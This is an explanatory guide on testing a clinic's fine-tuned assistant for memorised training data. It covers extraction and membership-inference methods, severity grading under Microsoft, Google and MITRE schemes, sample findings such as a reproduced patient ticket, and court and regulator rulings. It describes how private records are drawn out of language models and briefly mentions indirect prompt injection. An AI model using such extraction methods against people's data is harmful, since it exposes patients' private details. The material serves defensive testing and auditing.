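*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that producing a piece of text does not prove that a model memorised it, because a model can produce the answer to a sum it has never seen.

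In one study, researchers trained small models on web text cut into 64-token sequences, then compared how often the models completed training sequences and 10,000 unseen ones. With very little training data, the models completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the researchers added data, the completion rate for training sequences fell until it almost equalled the rate for unseen text. They conclude that when a dataset is large enough and free of duplicates, general predictability explains all successful extraction.

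Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen text may have included near-copies of training text, which would make the two rates look more alike than they should. Morris and colleagues started from a collection that its publishers had already deduplicated, then removed a further 1–2% of sequences that became identical when cut to 64 tokens. How much the objection matters depends on how many near-copies remained.

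The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The experiment by Morris and colleagues is a matched comparison, and Cooper and colleagues would also not claim memorisation when training text and unseen text have the same rate. But the result doesn't rule out memorisation in cases where training text scores far above its controls. Morris and colleagues also removed repeated text, which is common in real training data and which models memorise most readily. An average rate can also hide a few records that the model has memorised very well.

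Morris and colleagues propose their own measure, which compares the probability of one text under two models. The second, called the reference model, is usually larger and trained on more data, and it stands for what a good model could predict anyway:

memorised information in bits = log₂(higher of the two models' probabilities ÷ reference model's probability)

If the reference model gives a ticket a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the clinic's model gives it 10⁻¹⁵, the clinic's model holds about 50 bits of information about the ticket. The matched comparison keeps the same model and changes the text. This is easier for the clinic because it needs only some spare tickets, not a second, better model.

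### What membership inference adds

A tester with the training data can look up each output, but an outside tester can't and may use membership inference to judge which outputs came from the training data. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested how well this works with GPT-Neo 1.3B and 1,000 passages that each appeared once in its training data. For each 50-token prefix, they generated 20 possible suffixes and used membership inference to pick the most likely one.

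Choosing the suffix with the highest probability gave the right answer for 50.8% of the prefixes. The best of the more elaborate methods reached only about 51%. Nearly half of the chosen suffixes were therefore wrong, even though the passages came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy to extract.

Membership inference was more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen suffix. The best method compares how probable the suffix is with and without its prefix:

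score = log P(suffix alone) ÷ log P(suffix after the prefix)

Suppose two suffixes each have a probability of 10⁻⁵ when they follow their prefixes. One is a patient's unusual story, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ without its prefix, so it scores 12 (60/5). The other is a standard closing sentence, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ without its prefix, so it scores only 2 (10/5).

With a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong suffixes, this method accepted 40.9% of the right ones. Plain probability did almost as well, at 37.2%. Accepting 95% of the right suffixes would have meant also accepting 42% of the wrong ones.

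Whether these rates are good enough depends on how many guesses are right to begin with. In the experiment, about half were right, so roughly nine in ten accepted guesses were right. Suppose an outsider collects 10,000 guesses from the clinic's assistant and only 100 are right. The same threshold would accept 41 right guesses and 495 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten accepted guesses would be wrong. Membership inference can help an outside tester decide which outputs to send to the clinic first, but it can't replace a search of the tickets.

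Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails and prompted them with the text before a phone number:

| Times the email appeared in fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| Three times | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| Five times | 73.6% | 94.4% |

These are high rates for data that appeared only once. But the Enron emails have been public for years, and the same phone numbers recur in people's signatures, so the models may have learned some of them elsewhere. The rates rose with repetition, which suggests that fine-tuning caused much of the effect. Plain probability again predicted well which numbers were right, with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models.

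Membership inference can detect memorisation that extraction misses. Morris and colleagues found that even when models reproduced no training sequences, a simple test of how well the model predicted each sequence identified the training data with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test gets weaker as the training data grows, and they predict that it would do no better than guessing for an average record in the general training data of today's large models. The clinic's 10,000 tickets are a tiny dataset by comparison, so membership inference is probably a much greater risk for them. However, the prediction is based on models trained from scratch, not fine-tuned ones.

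### When no good control exists

Sometimes the tester can't find text that is comparable to the record but was not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of most language models. There will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle, so the tester has to use a looser comparison, such as newer detective stories or a wide range of recent English prose.

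If the controls match the records less closely, a tester can compensate by setting a stricter threshold. Cooper and colleagues did this by applying the highest of the thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every book, which can only reduce the share that counts as memorised. The test report should explain where the controls came from, how they differ from the records and whether anyone checked them for older text.

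If the clinic used all its tickets for training, it has several options:

- Tickets from the following months are the closest match, once the tester has removed any that repeat or quote older ones.
- Another clinic's tickets can work, but the assistant will probably find them harder to predict because the staff write differently. The threshold may then be too low.
- For a random booking code, the tester needs no control tickets and can use the same ranking as for a canary.

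The clinic could also compare each ticket's probability before and after fine-tuning, but it would need controls, because fine-tuning teaches the model the clinic's general style and so makes unseen tickets more probable too.

A tester with no usable controls can report a match, its length and the results of the other checks, but can't give a false-positive rate. The missing rate matters little when the match is 200 consecutive words of a patient's letter. For a ten-word match, the tester should report only that the output resembles a ticket.

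## What counts as a finding, and how serious is it?

A result becomes a finding when the tester has confirmed the exposure and can reproduce it. The test report records the finding with its evidence and severity rating. For storage, the tester must show that someone could reach data they had no right to. For queries, the tester must also trace the output to a particular training record.

### Conditions for reporting a result

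For a storage finding, the tester records the identity they used, the data it read or could list, and why it had no right to that data. The reason comes from the clinic's table of expected results. Either opening the marker file or seeing a list of files is enough for a finding.

A weakness does not count as a finding if it doesn't let anyone reach the data. Examples include an overridden public access policy and the missing encryption that the OWASP test looks for.

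A query finding has to meet four conditions:

1. The record is real, and the clinic's staff can find it in their files.
2. The record was in the training data. A ticket that arrived after fine-tuning must have come from somewhere else.
3. The tester did not supply the details, and neither did the system prompt, an earlier message or the retrieval store.
4. The record comes out again when someone repeats a written procedure.

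If the match is short or uses standard phrases, it must also pass the matched comparison.

The fourth condition causes trouble in practice. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), written by two Google employees, describes the first year of Google's rewards for bugs in its generative AI products. Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Staff sometimes could not reproduce a fault even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently, and a fault may disappear and return as Google changes a model's fine-tuning. If a fault appears only once in a hundred tries, staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or they need to keep trying.

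Reporting how often a record appears helps others reproduce the finding. If a record appears in 1% of replies, someone who tries 20 times has only about an 18% chance of seeing it. If the tester reports "eight of 200 tries", along with the model version and settings, the next person can estimate how many tries to make. The tester should count only tries made after the record first appeared. Among 10,000 prompts, a few unlikely outputs will appear once by chance, and counting that first appearance would make the rate look too high.

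Membership inference doesn't meet these conditions because it recovers no text. The tester should report it as a different kind of result, with its false-positive rate.

Each finding should cover one cause. If the clinic's assistant can complete 95 tickets because of the same fine-tuning run, the report should record one finding with 95 affected tickets.

### What makes a finding more serious

Severity depends on how much harm an exposure could do and how easily someone could cause it. The clinic could judge both from five factors:

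| Factor | More serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A named patient's diagnosis | A question about opening hours |
| Already public | The details exist only in the clinic's files | Anyone can find the same details online |
| People affected | Thousands of patients | One patient |
| Access and queries | A visitor to the chat window needs 25 tries | Someone with the weights needs a million tries |
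| Prior knowledge | The attacker knows the patient's name | The attacker knows all but one word of the ticket |

When deciding whether exposed details are already public, the tester should consider them together. For example, a patient may print her phone number on her business website, but a ticket that links the number to fertility treatment reveals something the website doesn't.

A finding that affects few people should not automatically get a low severity grade. A leak of one patient's HIV status may do more harm than a leak of 5,000 appointment times.

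### What the attacker already knows

The effect of prior knowledge is the hardest of the five to judge without an experiment. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) measured it with EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next entries in a patient's hospital record. The entries are standard codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and lab results instead of free text. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records, so the researchers knew which patients were in the training data.

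The researchers gave the model different amounts of each patient's record, from age alone to the first 50 codes. They removed any code directly related to the condition they were testing for and had the model generate many possible continuations. They flagged a patient if a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

The table gives the AUC for telling patients with the condition from those without it. The number after it is how many patients with the condition the model correctly flagged:

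| What the attacker knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55; 0 patients | 0.62; 0 patients | 0.60; 0 patients |
| First 10 codes | 0.67; 6 | 0.71; 49 | 0.67; 8 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70; 8 | 0.72; 41 | 0.68; 11 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74; 23 | 0.75; 162 | 0.72; 202 |

The study labels the patient numbers as positive predictions, but they match its precision figures only if they count just the correct predictions. With 50 codes, 72% of the mental health flags were right, compared with 58% for substance abuse and 41% for infectious disease. The model still missed most patients, flagging only 11.4% of those with a mental health condition and 1.8% of those with an infectious disease.

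An attacker who knew only a patient's age therefore learned almost nothing. One who knew 50 codes could learn a lot about some patients, but would already have part of their hospital records. Such an attacker is more likely to be a hospital employee or an insurer than a stranger.

These numbers do not measure how much the model memorised, because any good medical model guesses better when it has more information. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of white blood cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as reasonable medical inference. They are more suspicious of a case where the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so a doctor might also have suspected alcohol abuse.

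The study reports no comparison of these results with those for patients outside the training data. Its separate membership inference test, on 10,000 records, found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Ordinary prediction may therefore explain most of the correct flags.

To tell the two apart, the researchers changed a personal detail in the prompt and kept everything else the same. If the sensitive diagnosis then disappears, the model has probably connected it with one individual. They first tried this on a toy model built to produce a rare digit, 9, whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. When they changed the first digit, the share of outputs containing a 9 fell from 100% to about 2.5%, so the check works when memorisation is this extreme.

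Age is the only demographic information EHRMamba2 takes, so the test could change only that. In the two cases described most fully, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar for patients of about the same age. This suggests that the model had learned general patterns. However, many patients share an age, so changing it is a weak check for memorisation of one person.

The researchers also tried prompts with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these prompts led to high scores for a sensitive condition, but they mentioned dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, which already largely revealed the condition. The model flagged no patients aged 85 or over, whatever information the researchers gave it.

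A close match was not necessarily harmful either. The generated records closest to real ones consisted mostly of routine lab tests with normal results. The clinic should therefore grade a reproduced ticket by what it reveals rather than by its length.

The tester can use both parts of this design on the clinic's tickets. After confirming a query finding, the tester repeats the query with less and less of the ticket in the prompt to see how little of it an attacker needs. The tester then changes the patient's name or age and checks whether the private details still appear.

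### How Microsoft, Google and MITRE classify exposures

Microsoft uses a severity table to sort reports about its AI systems. As it stood in November 2024, the table graded attacks on training data by what the attacker learns and how confidential the data is:

| What the attacker does | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
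| Infers a missing detail of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Infers that a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Infers a sensitive property of the whole dataset | Moderate | Low | Low |

Microsoft's highest severity rating is "Critical", one level above "Important". Microsoft gives it to the theft of a confidential model through queries, but never to the reconstruction of a record. That order makes sense for a company protecting an expensive model, but the clinic would probably reverse it because its patients' messages matter more than the model.

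The table applies only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident or accurate, but Microsoft doesn't set a numerical threshold. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is. The table doesn't cover the number of people affected or what the attacker knew beforehand.

The table doesn't cover open storage. Microsoft (2023) added the table to an older classification that already covered ordinary security faults. If someone obtains training data through a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft grades the exposure under the older rules for information disclosure.

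Google pays outside researchers for reports of faults in its products. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted training data extraction only if it revealed information that was both sensitive and non-public. The rules also excluded invented answers and copyright complaints, for which Google had a separate reporting channel.

Google set the reward by impact and probability. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability took into account what the attacker needed first, such as a victim's ID or access to their device, and how likely the victim was to notice. A report could earn up to $13,337 if both were high, and earned $1,337 if one was high and the other low.

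In October 2025, Google moved AI faults into a separate reward program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that researchers must verify a fault themselves and show a clear threat. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that faults that expose sensitive data to theft earn up to $15,000 in Google's main and standard products and up to $10,000 in others.

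Neither article names training data extraction among the attacks that qualify. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, focuses on data theft and unwanted actions caused by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI system reads. A private training record might still qualify as sensitive data, but the older rules are clearer about extraction.

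MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, which the US nonprofit MITRE still updates. Its entry AML.T0024, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", covers the theft of private information by querying a model. The July 2026 version has three entries beneath it:

- AML.T0024.000 covers inferring whether a record was in the training data, or inferring characteristics of the whole dataset.
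- AML.T0024.001 covers reconstructing training data from the confidence scores that a model returns.
- AML.T0024.002 covers making a working copy of the model itself.

MITRE labels each technique by maturity, from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized", but doesn't grade severity. The main entry, AML.T0024, is "Realized", as is the technique for copying a model, but both training data techniques are only "Feasible". A tester who reports a leaked ticket under AML.T0024 should therefore not cite the "Realized" label as proof that criminals are extracting training records.

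None of the three narrower entries quite fits an assistant that simply writes out a patient's ticket, so the main entry is the better choice. For an open bucket, the tester could use AML.T0035, which covers collecting models and datasets, and AML.T0025, which covers stealing them by conventional hacking.

The three differ on several results that a tester is likely to have:

| Result | Microsoft's table | Google's March 2025 rules | MITRE ATLAS |
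|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of a private record | Important | Accepted if sensitive | AML.T0024, no severity |
| A close copy with a few wrong words | Counts if accurate enough | Unclear, as the rules say "verbatim" | No rule |
| Public text | Low | Excluded | The entry concerns private data |
| Membership inference alone | Moderate or Low | Treated as another name for extraction | A separate technique |

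Google's use of "membership inference" as another name for extraction is a mistake, or at least very loose.

Microsoft and Google also disagree about public text, and this disagreement has larger consequences. Most of the passages that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT and confirmed as training data were on the public web, but the same method also produced people's contact details. Microsoft would grade the public passages "Low", while Google would exclude them. Google's position is reasonable for a program that pays for each report, since copying a public page reveals no secret. The clinic is better off recording such results as "Low", as Microsoft would, because a method that extracts public text may also extract private tickets.

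Neither company's grade determines the legal consequences. Extracting most of a published novel reveals no secret, but the publisher may still have a claim.

### An open backup bucket

The clinic's first storage test found a public policy on the nightly backup bucket, which an account-wide block overrode. Suppose an administrator removes the block before anyone corrects the policy. The tester tries again, and the weakness has become a finding:

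| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Anonymous visitor on an outside network, with no account or key |
| Expected result | Refused |
| Observed result | Listed 31 backup files and opened the marker file |
| Evidence | The marker's random string, the exact request, the time, the matching line in the access log and a copy of the policy |
| Data at risk | All 10,000 tickets, judging by file names and sizes; the tester opened none |
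| Earlier access | No other anonymous requests in 12 days of logs; unknown before that |
| Severity | Critical |
| Repair | Remove the public policy and restore the account-wide block |
| Retest | The same request, with "refused" as the expected result |

This finding gets the highest grade because it is serious on all five factors. The tickets are sensitive and not public, they concern thousands of patients, and a stranger can download them with one request and almost no prior knowledge. The stranger must first find the bucket, but the cases in the news show that people search for open storage all the time.

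The clinic should preserve the logs before making the repair, in case it needs to find out who else read the files. The row on earlier access should state the period the logs cover, because "no sign of misuse" alone would sound much more reassuring than 12 days of logs can justify.

### A ticket reproduced from its opening line

In the query test, the assistant completes a real ticket from its first 12 words. The rest of the ticket contains the patient's diagnosis and phone number.

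| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Ticket 4417, which staff found in the final fine-tuning file |
| Access | The public chat window, with search switched off for the test account |
| Procedure | A new session for each try, the same 12 words, the usual settings and a fixed model version |
| Result | The rest of the ticket appeared in 8 of 200 tries, with at most five wrong words |
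| Private details | The diagnosis and phone number matched exactly; neither was in the input |
| Comparison | The text was more probable than the equivalent text from all 999 held-out tickets |
| Severity | Important |
| Repair | Remove the ticket and its near-copies and retrain; filter the output until then |
| Retest | Another 200 tries with the same procedure |

Eight successes in 200 tries is a rate of 4%, although the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The clinic's limit of 100 messages a day per visitor therefore gives this patient little protection. At 4%, a visitor who knows the opening line has about a 98% chance of seeing the ticket within a day, and even at 2% the chance is about 87%.

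The tester then repeats the test with less information:

| What the tester types | Tries that revealed the diagnosis or phone number |
|---|---|
| The patient's name | 0 of 200 |
| The patient's name and the month of the message | 0 of 200 |
| The first five words of the ticket | 1 of 200 |
| The first 12 words of the ticket | 8 of 200 |

A stranger is unlikely to know the first 12 words, but a relative who once saw the message on the patient's phone might, and that relative may be the person the patient wanted to keep it from. A result of 0 in 200 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so the report shouldn't say that the name alone is harmless.

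The ticket is graded "Important" rather than "Critical" because the attacker needs to know how it begins and the finding so far concerns one patient. If a wider test shows that the assistant can complete 95 tickets, the clinic should update the finding and reconsider the grade. The grade would be the same under Microsoft's table if the ticket counted as confidential.

The retest needs enough tries to detect a failed repair. If the record still appeared in 4% of replies, the chance of not seeing it in 200 tries would be about one in 3,500. For a record that originally appeared in only 1% of replies, that chance would be 13%, so the tester would need more tries.

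### A phone number that the tester rejects

A scanner prompts the assistant for examples of past enquiries. The assistant produces a message from a woman with a sore shoulder, including her full name and a correctly formatted phone number, and the scanner reports a leak of personal data.

The clinic's staff search all the training tickets and find neither the name nor the number. The tester repeats the prompt 100 times and gets 97 different phone numbers, none of them more than twice. The result fails the first two conditions, because nobody can find a real record and nothing connects the number with the training data. The variation also suggests that the assistant is inventing numbers, but it is not proof on its own, since a memorised number can also appear rarely.

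The tester records the result as "rejected: no matching record" and gives it no severity. Google's AI program similarly doesn't reward researchers just for making a model invent things, according to heise's *Google*.

The tester should keep the rejected result in an appendix, with the prompt, the reply, the date and the staff's search. The next tester can then avoid repeating the work, and readers can see how many suspicious replies it took to produce each finding. The appendix should also state that the search covered only the clinic's tickets, so the number could still come from a web page in the supplier's general training data.

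The invented number may happen to belong to a real person with no connection to the clinic. That is a reason to stop the assistant from giving out phone numbers and to remove this one from the report, but it doesn't make the reply a leak.

### Keeping evidence without spreading patients' data

A test report often reaches managers, engineers and suppliers who have no right to read patients' messages. Quoting the leaked ticket in the report would expose the same patient again, so the tester should keep two versions of the evidence.

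The full version contains the exact prompt, the complete replies and the original ticket. The clinic stores it in an encrypted file that only a few named people can open, and sets a date for deleting it. This file holds another copy of training data, so it belongs on the clinic's list of data stores.

The main report replaces the private details with labels, so the leaked ticket might appear as "[opening line withheld] … my [CONDITION] has come back, please ring me on [PHONE]." The report also includes the ticket's reference number, the length of the match, the number of wrong words and a statement that a named member of staff compared the condition and phone number with the original. The tester has to redact the prompt too, because it is in the patient's own words.

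Hiding only part of a detail often fails. If the report shows the last four digits of a phone number, there are only 10,000 possible endings, so in a clinic with 10,000 patients, on average about one will match. Anyone with the patient list could probably work out who it is. The tester should replace the whole number.

A hash of the number isn't safe either. Anyone who knows the area code can use an ordinary computer to hash all ten million possible numbers in seconds and find the match. To show that two findings involve the same number, the tester can use an arbitrary label such as "Phone A", which works just as well and reveals nothing about the number.

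Free text needs a human reader because software may miss a person the text describes but doesn't name. Screenshots, file names and spreadsheet tabs can still contain details the tester removed from the text.

In its March 2025 rules, Google told researchers to use only their own accounts and never try to access anyone else's data. This is easy to follow in a storage test with marker files, but in a query test, the tester can't know whose record a model will produce until it appears. The closest the tester can come to following the rule is to stop once there is enough evidence to confirm the fault, and let the clinic's staff find out how many other patients it affects.

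## What do regulators and courts conclude from extraction results?

Regulators and courts use extraction results to decide the legal status of a model, as well as whether its output is lawful. The question in data protection law is whether a model that can reproduce people's details is itself personal data, and in copyright law whether a model that can reproduce a song or a book contains a copy of it. If the answer to either is yes, whoever holds the model file may have legal duties or liabilities even if nobody extracts anything from it.

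### Is the model itself personal data?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person and does not cover anonymous information. If the clinic's fine-tuned assistant is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model file when the clinic stores it or passes it to a partner. Otherwise, the clinic is handling its patients' data whenever it does either.

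National authorities had no common position on this, so in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together, for an opinion. The EDPB issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) three months later.

The EDPB decided that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case. A model's parameters contain no readable records, but the EDPB reasons that the information encoded in them can still relate to a person if someone can obtain it from the model. Even false information could count as personal data, such as a wrong diagnosis that a model gives for a real patient in its training data, although a tester would not call that extraction.

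Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it. For any other model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

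The EDPB uses "extraction" more narrowly than most researchers do, mainly to mean working out personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. The clinic's output filter could therefore help meet the second condition but not the first.

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. In the clinic's query test, the assistant completed ticket 4417 in 8 of 200 tries. That result would make it very hard for the clinic to call the model anonymous, even if the other 9,999 tickets were safe.

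The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Authorities have to consider all the means that the clinic or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including:

- what the training data is like, for example how unusual each record is;
- who can get access to the model;
- what else an attacker might already know, and how much time and money it would take to find out;
- what technology is available now and how it is developing.

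An authority may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anybody can download. It should also consider whether the model could leak. If a storage test finds that the clinic's model files are open to the public, direct access is much more likely, which weakens any claim that the model is anonymous.

### What evidence the EDPB expects

The clinic has to prove its claim. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the clinic took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the authority can find that the clinic failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

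The EDPB wants authorities to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests. It lists membership inference, reproduction of training data and reconstruction among the attacks to test for. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

Membership inference results matter more here than in an ordinary test report because an authority could treat them as a sign that the model holds information about identifiable patients. The clinic should therefore keep them with its other evidence.

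The EDPB says the documents should ideally include reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results. It also asks for measures of how likely re-identification is, and for the ratio of training data to parameters. That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because a model trained on far more data than it could memorise can still reproduce the few records that appear many times.

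The opinion also affects organisations that use someone else's model. If a supplier's model contains personal data, the clinic should check that the supplier did not obtain or use the data unlawfully, for example by looking at the data's sources and any rulings against the supplier. The check should be more thorough when the clinic's use carries more risk. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that it is now anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use.

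That gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warns that national authorities do not always agree on the general principles of anonymisation, so they may respond differently to such claims. A developer that operates in several countries would be wise to prepare evidence for the strictest authority.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

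The clearest ruling on memorisation and copyright is the Munich Regional Court's (LG München I) *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The court decided most of the case in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

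For evidence, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and then asked for the chorus or a particular verse. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off in the custom assistants. ChatGPT produced altered versions of the lyrics, which GEMA set beside the originals. The court recorded that the lyrics had been in the training data.

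The lawyers had also told the custom assistants that they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. This instruction contained none of the lyrics, so it does not weaken the evidence of memorisation. It could matter more to who is responsible for the output, because the court accepted that a user who provokes an output may be responsible instead of the operator. However, it held that simple prompts do not make the user responsible.

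The court reached three main conclusions about the model:

1. A comparison of the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt can be enough to prove memorisation. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.
2. A memorised text is a copy under German law, because it is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. Nobody has to identify which parameters hold it, and it does not matter that they hold only probabilities.
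3. Germany's exception for text and data mining does not cover this copy. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the exception covers copying texts to create the training data but not the training of the model itself.

The court ordered the companies to stop copying the lyrics, both in the models and in the output, and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also held them liable for damages. The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

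The first conclusion rests on a less strict standard than the one used in research, which calls for a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. The difference probably matters little for whole verses of a known song, since a model would almost never produce them by chance. The court's reasoning about length and complexity would be much weaker for a single line made of common phrases.

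### Music from Suno

In July 2026, the same court went further in a case against Suno, a US company whose software generates music. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works, one of them only a chorus, "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in models in Germany. The works included "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool".

The Suno test was harder to interpret than the ChatGPT test. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's title, style and complete original lyrics, so any lyrics in the output could have come from the prompt. GEMA relied on the music instead, since the prompts gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It argued that a song's lyrics determine little of its melody beyond which syllables are stressed.

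GEMA also repeated the same prompts, from four times for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the 176 prompts would have produced 352 recordings. GEMA said it chose the output that showed the infringement most clearly, and that other outputs also infringed.

Choosing the best example is normal in a lawsuit, where one infringing output may be enough, but it doesn't show how many of the 352 recordings resembled the song. A tester should report that number. The tester should also give Suno the lyrics of songs released after it was trained, to measure how often its output resembles their real melodies by chance.

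### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

The English High Court reached the opposite conclusion in the same month as the first Munich ruling. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, and the court held that Stability's image-generation model, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy of Getty's images.

According to a passage Lemley and Cooper quote from the judgment, the model's weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and any one image has only a limited effect on the parameters.

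| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Text | Images |
| View of the parameters | They can hold a work even if nobody can find where | They do not directly store the training images |
| Is the model a copy? | Yes, of the nine lyrics | No |

The first part of the English passage cannot explain why the courts reached different results, because ChatGPT's parameters do not directly store song lyrics either. The second part is true of most training records but not of memorised ones, and researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper stress that the two courts considered different models and different evidence. The English ruling is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a long, exact match from a language model.

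### Rulings in the United States

By mid-2026, US courts had not decided whether a model contains a copy of the works it has memorised. They had mostly considered the broader claim that a model must be an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. Judges dismissed this claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In May 2026, a New York court in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* dismissed a similar claim about a music generator's output.

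These rulings do not settle what would happen if an author proved that a model could reproduce a particular book. Two California judges held in 2025 that training language models on copyrighted works was fair use, a defence that allows some unauthorised copying. A court might extend that defence to a memorised copy inside a model, but models are usually commercial products, which could count against fair use.

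### When does a probability become a copy?

Lemley and Cooper try to predict how US courts will answer. Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work from it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easy it is to get the work out, which would divide works into three groups:

- Llama 3.1 70B can produce the first Harry Potter book from a short prompt, and produces the same text every time under a fixed procedure. A court would probably find that the model contains a copy.
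- The same method recovered nothing close to the text of *Sandman Slim*, although the book was in the training data. A court would probably find no copy.
- Some works appear only after hundreds or thousands of tries, with a different output each time. Lemley and Cooper think these are probably not copies either.

Lemley and Cooper argue that in the last group, even an output that matches the passage is new, because the model creates each output when someone asks for it. They reason that if a passage appears once in 1,000 tries, nobody would say that the other 999 outputs were already stored in the model. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10²²⁵ possible 50-token continuations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They compare the model with Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel without containing one.

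A work can have a low probability and still fall outside this group. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may be the most likely continuation by a wide margin, and beam search will then often find it on the first try. A tester who reports only the 0.1% could make the passage look much harder to extract than it is.

The strongest objection is that the model's parameters do not change between tries. The randomness comes from the program that picks the tokens, as the Munich court noted in the Suno case. On this view, a memorised passage is fixed in the model however rarely it appears in the output, and the difficulty of extracting it affects only how much harm it does.

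The comparison with Word also fails, because a user has to type the whole novel into Word to get it out. Lemley and Cooper partly concede this. They accept that the memorised passage might have a probability of one in 1,000 when each of the other outputs has one in 100 million, and that this difference is meaningful. They also report probabilities no higher than about 10⁻¹⁶ for comparable books outside the training data. One in 1,000 is ten trillion times higher than that, so the information about the passage must have come from training.

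The US Copyright Office takes a position close to this objection. It considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper point out that it cites no cases. The Munich court reasons similarly. The objection seems right about what the parameters hold, but Lemley and Cooper may still be right about US courts, which could dismiss a copy as too trivial to count if nobody can practically extract it.

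Under their test, an unchanged model could also become a copy of a book when somebody publishes a better extraction method. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this problem and would prefer a law based only on whether a model's output infringes. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, although he had no clients as of July 2026.

Whether a model contains a copy of a book matters most to developers of open-weight models, because if it does, every download makes another copy. A company that keeps its model on its own servers makes far fewer copies. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

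### What to record for a regulator or a court

A test report written for engineers may leave out details that a lawyer will later need. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, more than six months before the Munich ruling, so by then nobody could have repeated GEMA's test there with that model. The saved chats were the evidence. A report like the one for ticket 4417 already covers the training file, the model version, the search setting and the comparison with held-out tickets. For a regulator or a court, the tester should also keep:

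- the date of the training run;
- any standing instructions in the input, so that others can judge whether the tester supplied the text or provoked the output;
- a note of how the tester confirmed that search was off;
- every output from every try, including the failures, and the rule for choosing any examples;
- results from both random sampling and a fixed method of picking tokens, where the tester has that access;
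- the original and the output side by side, with every difference marked;
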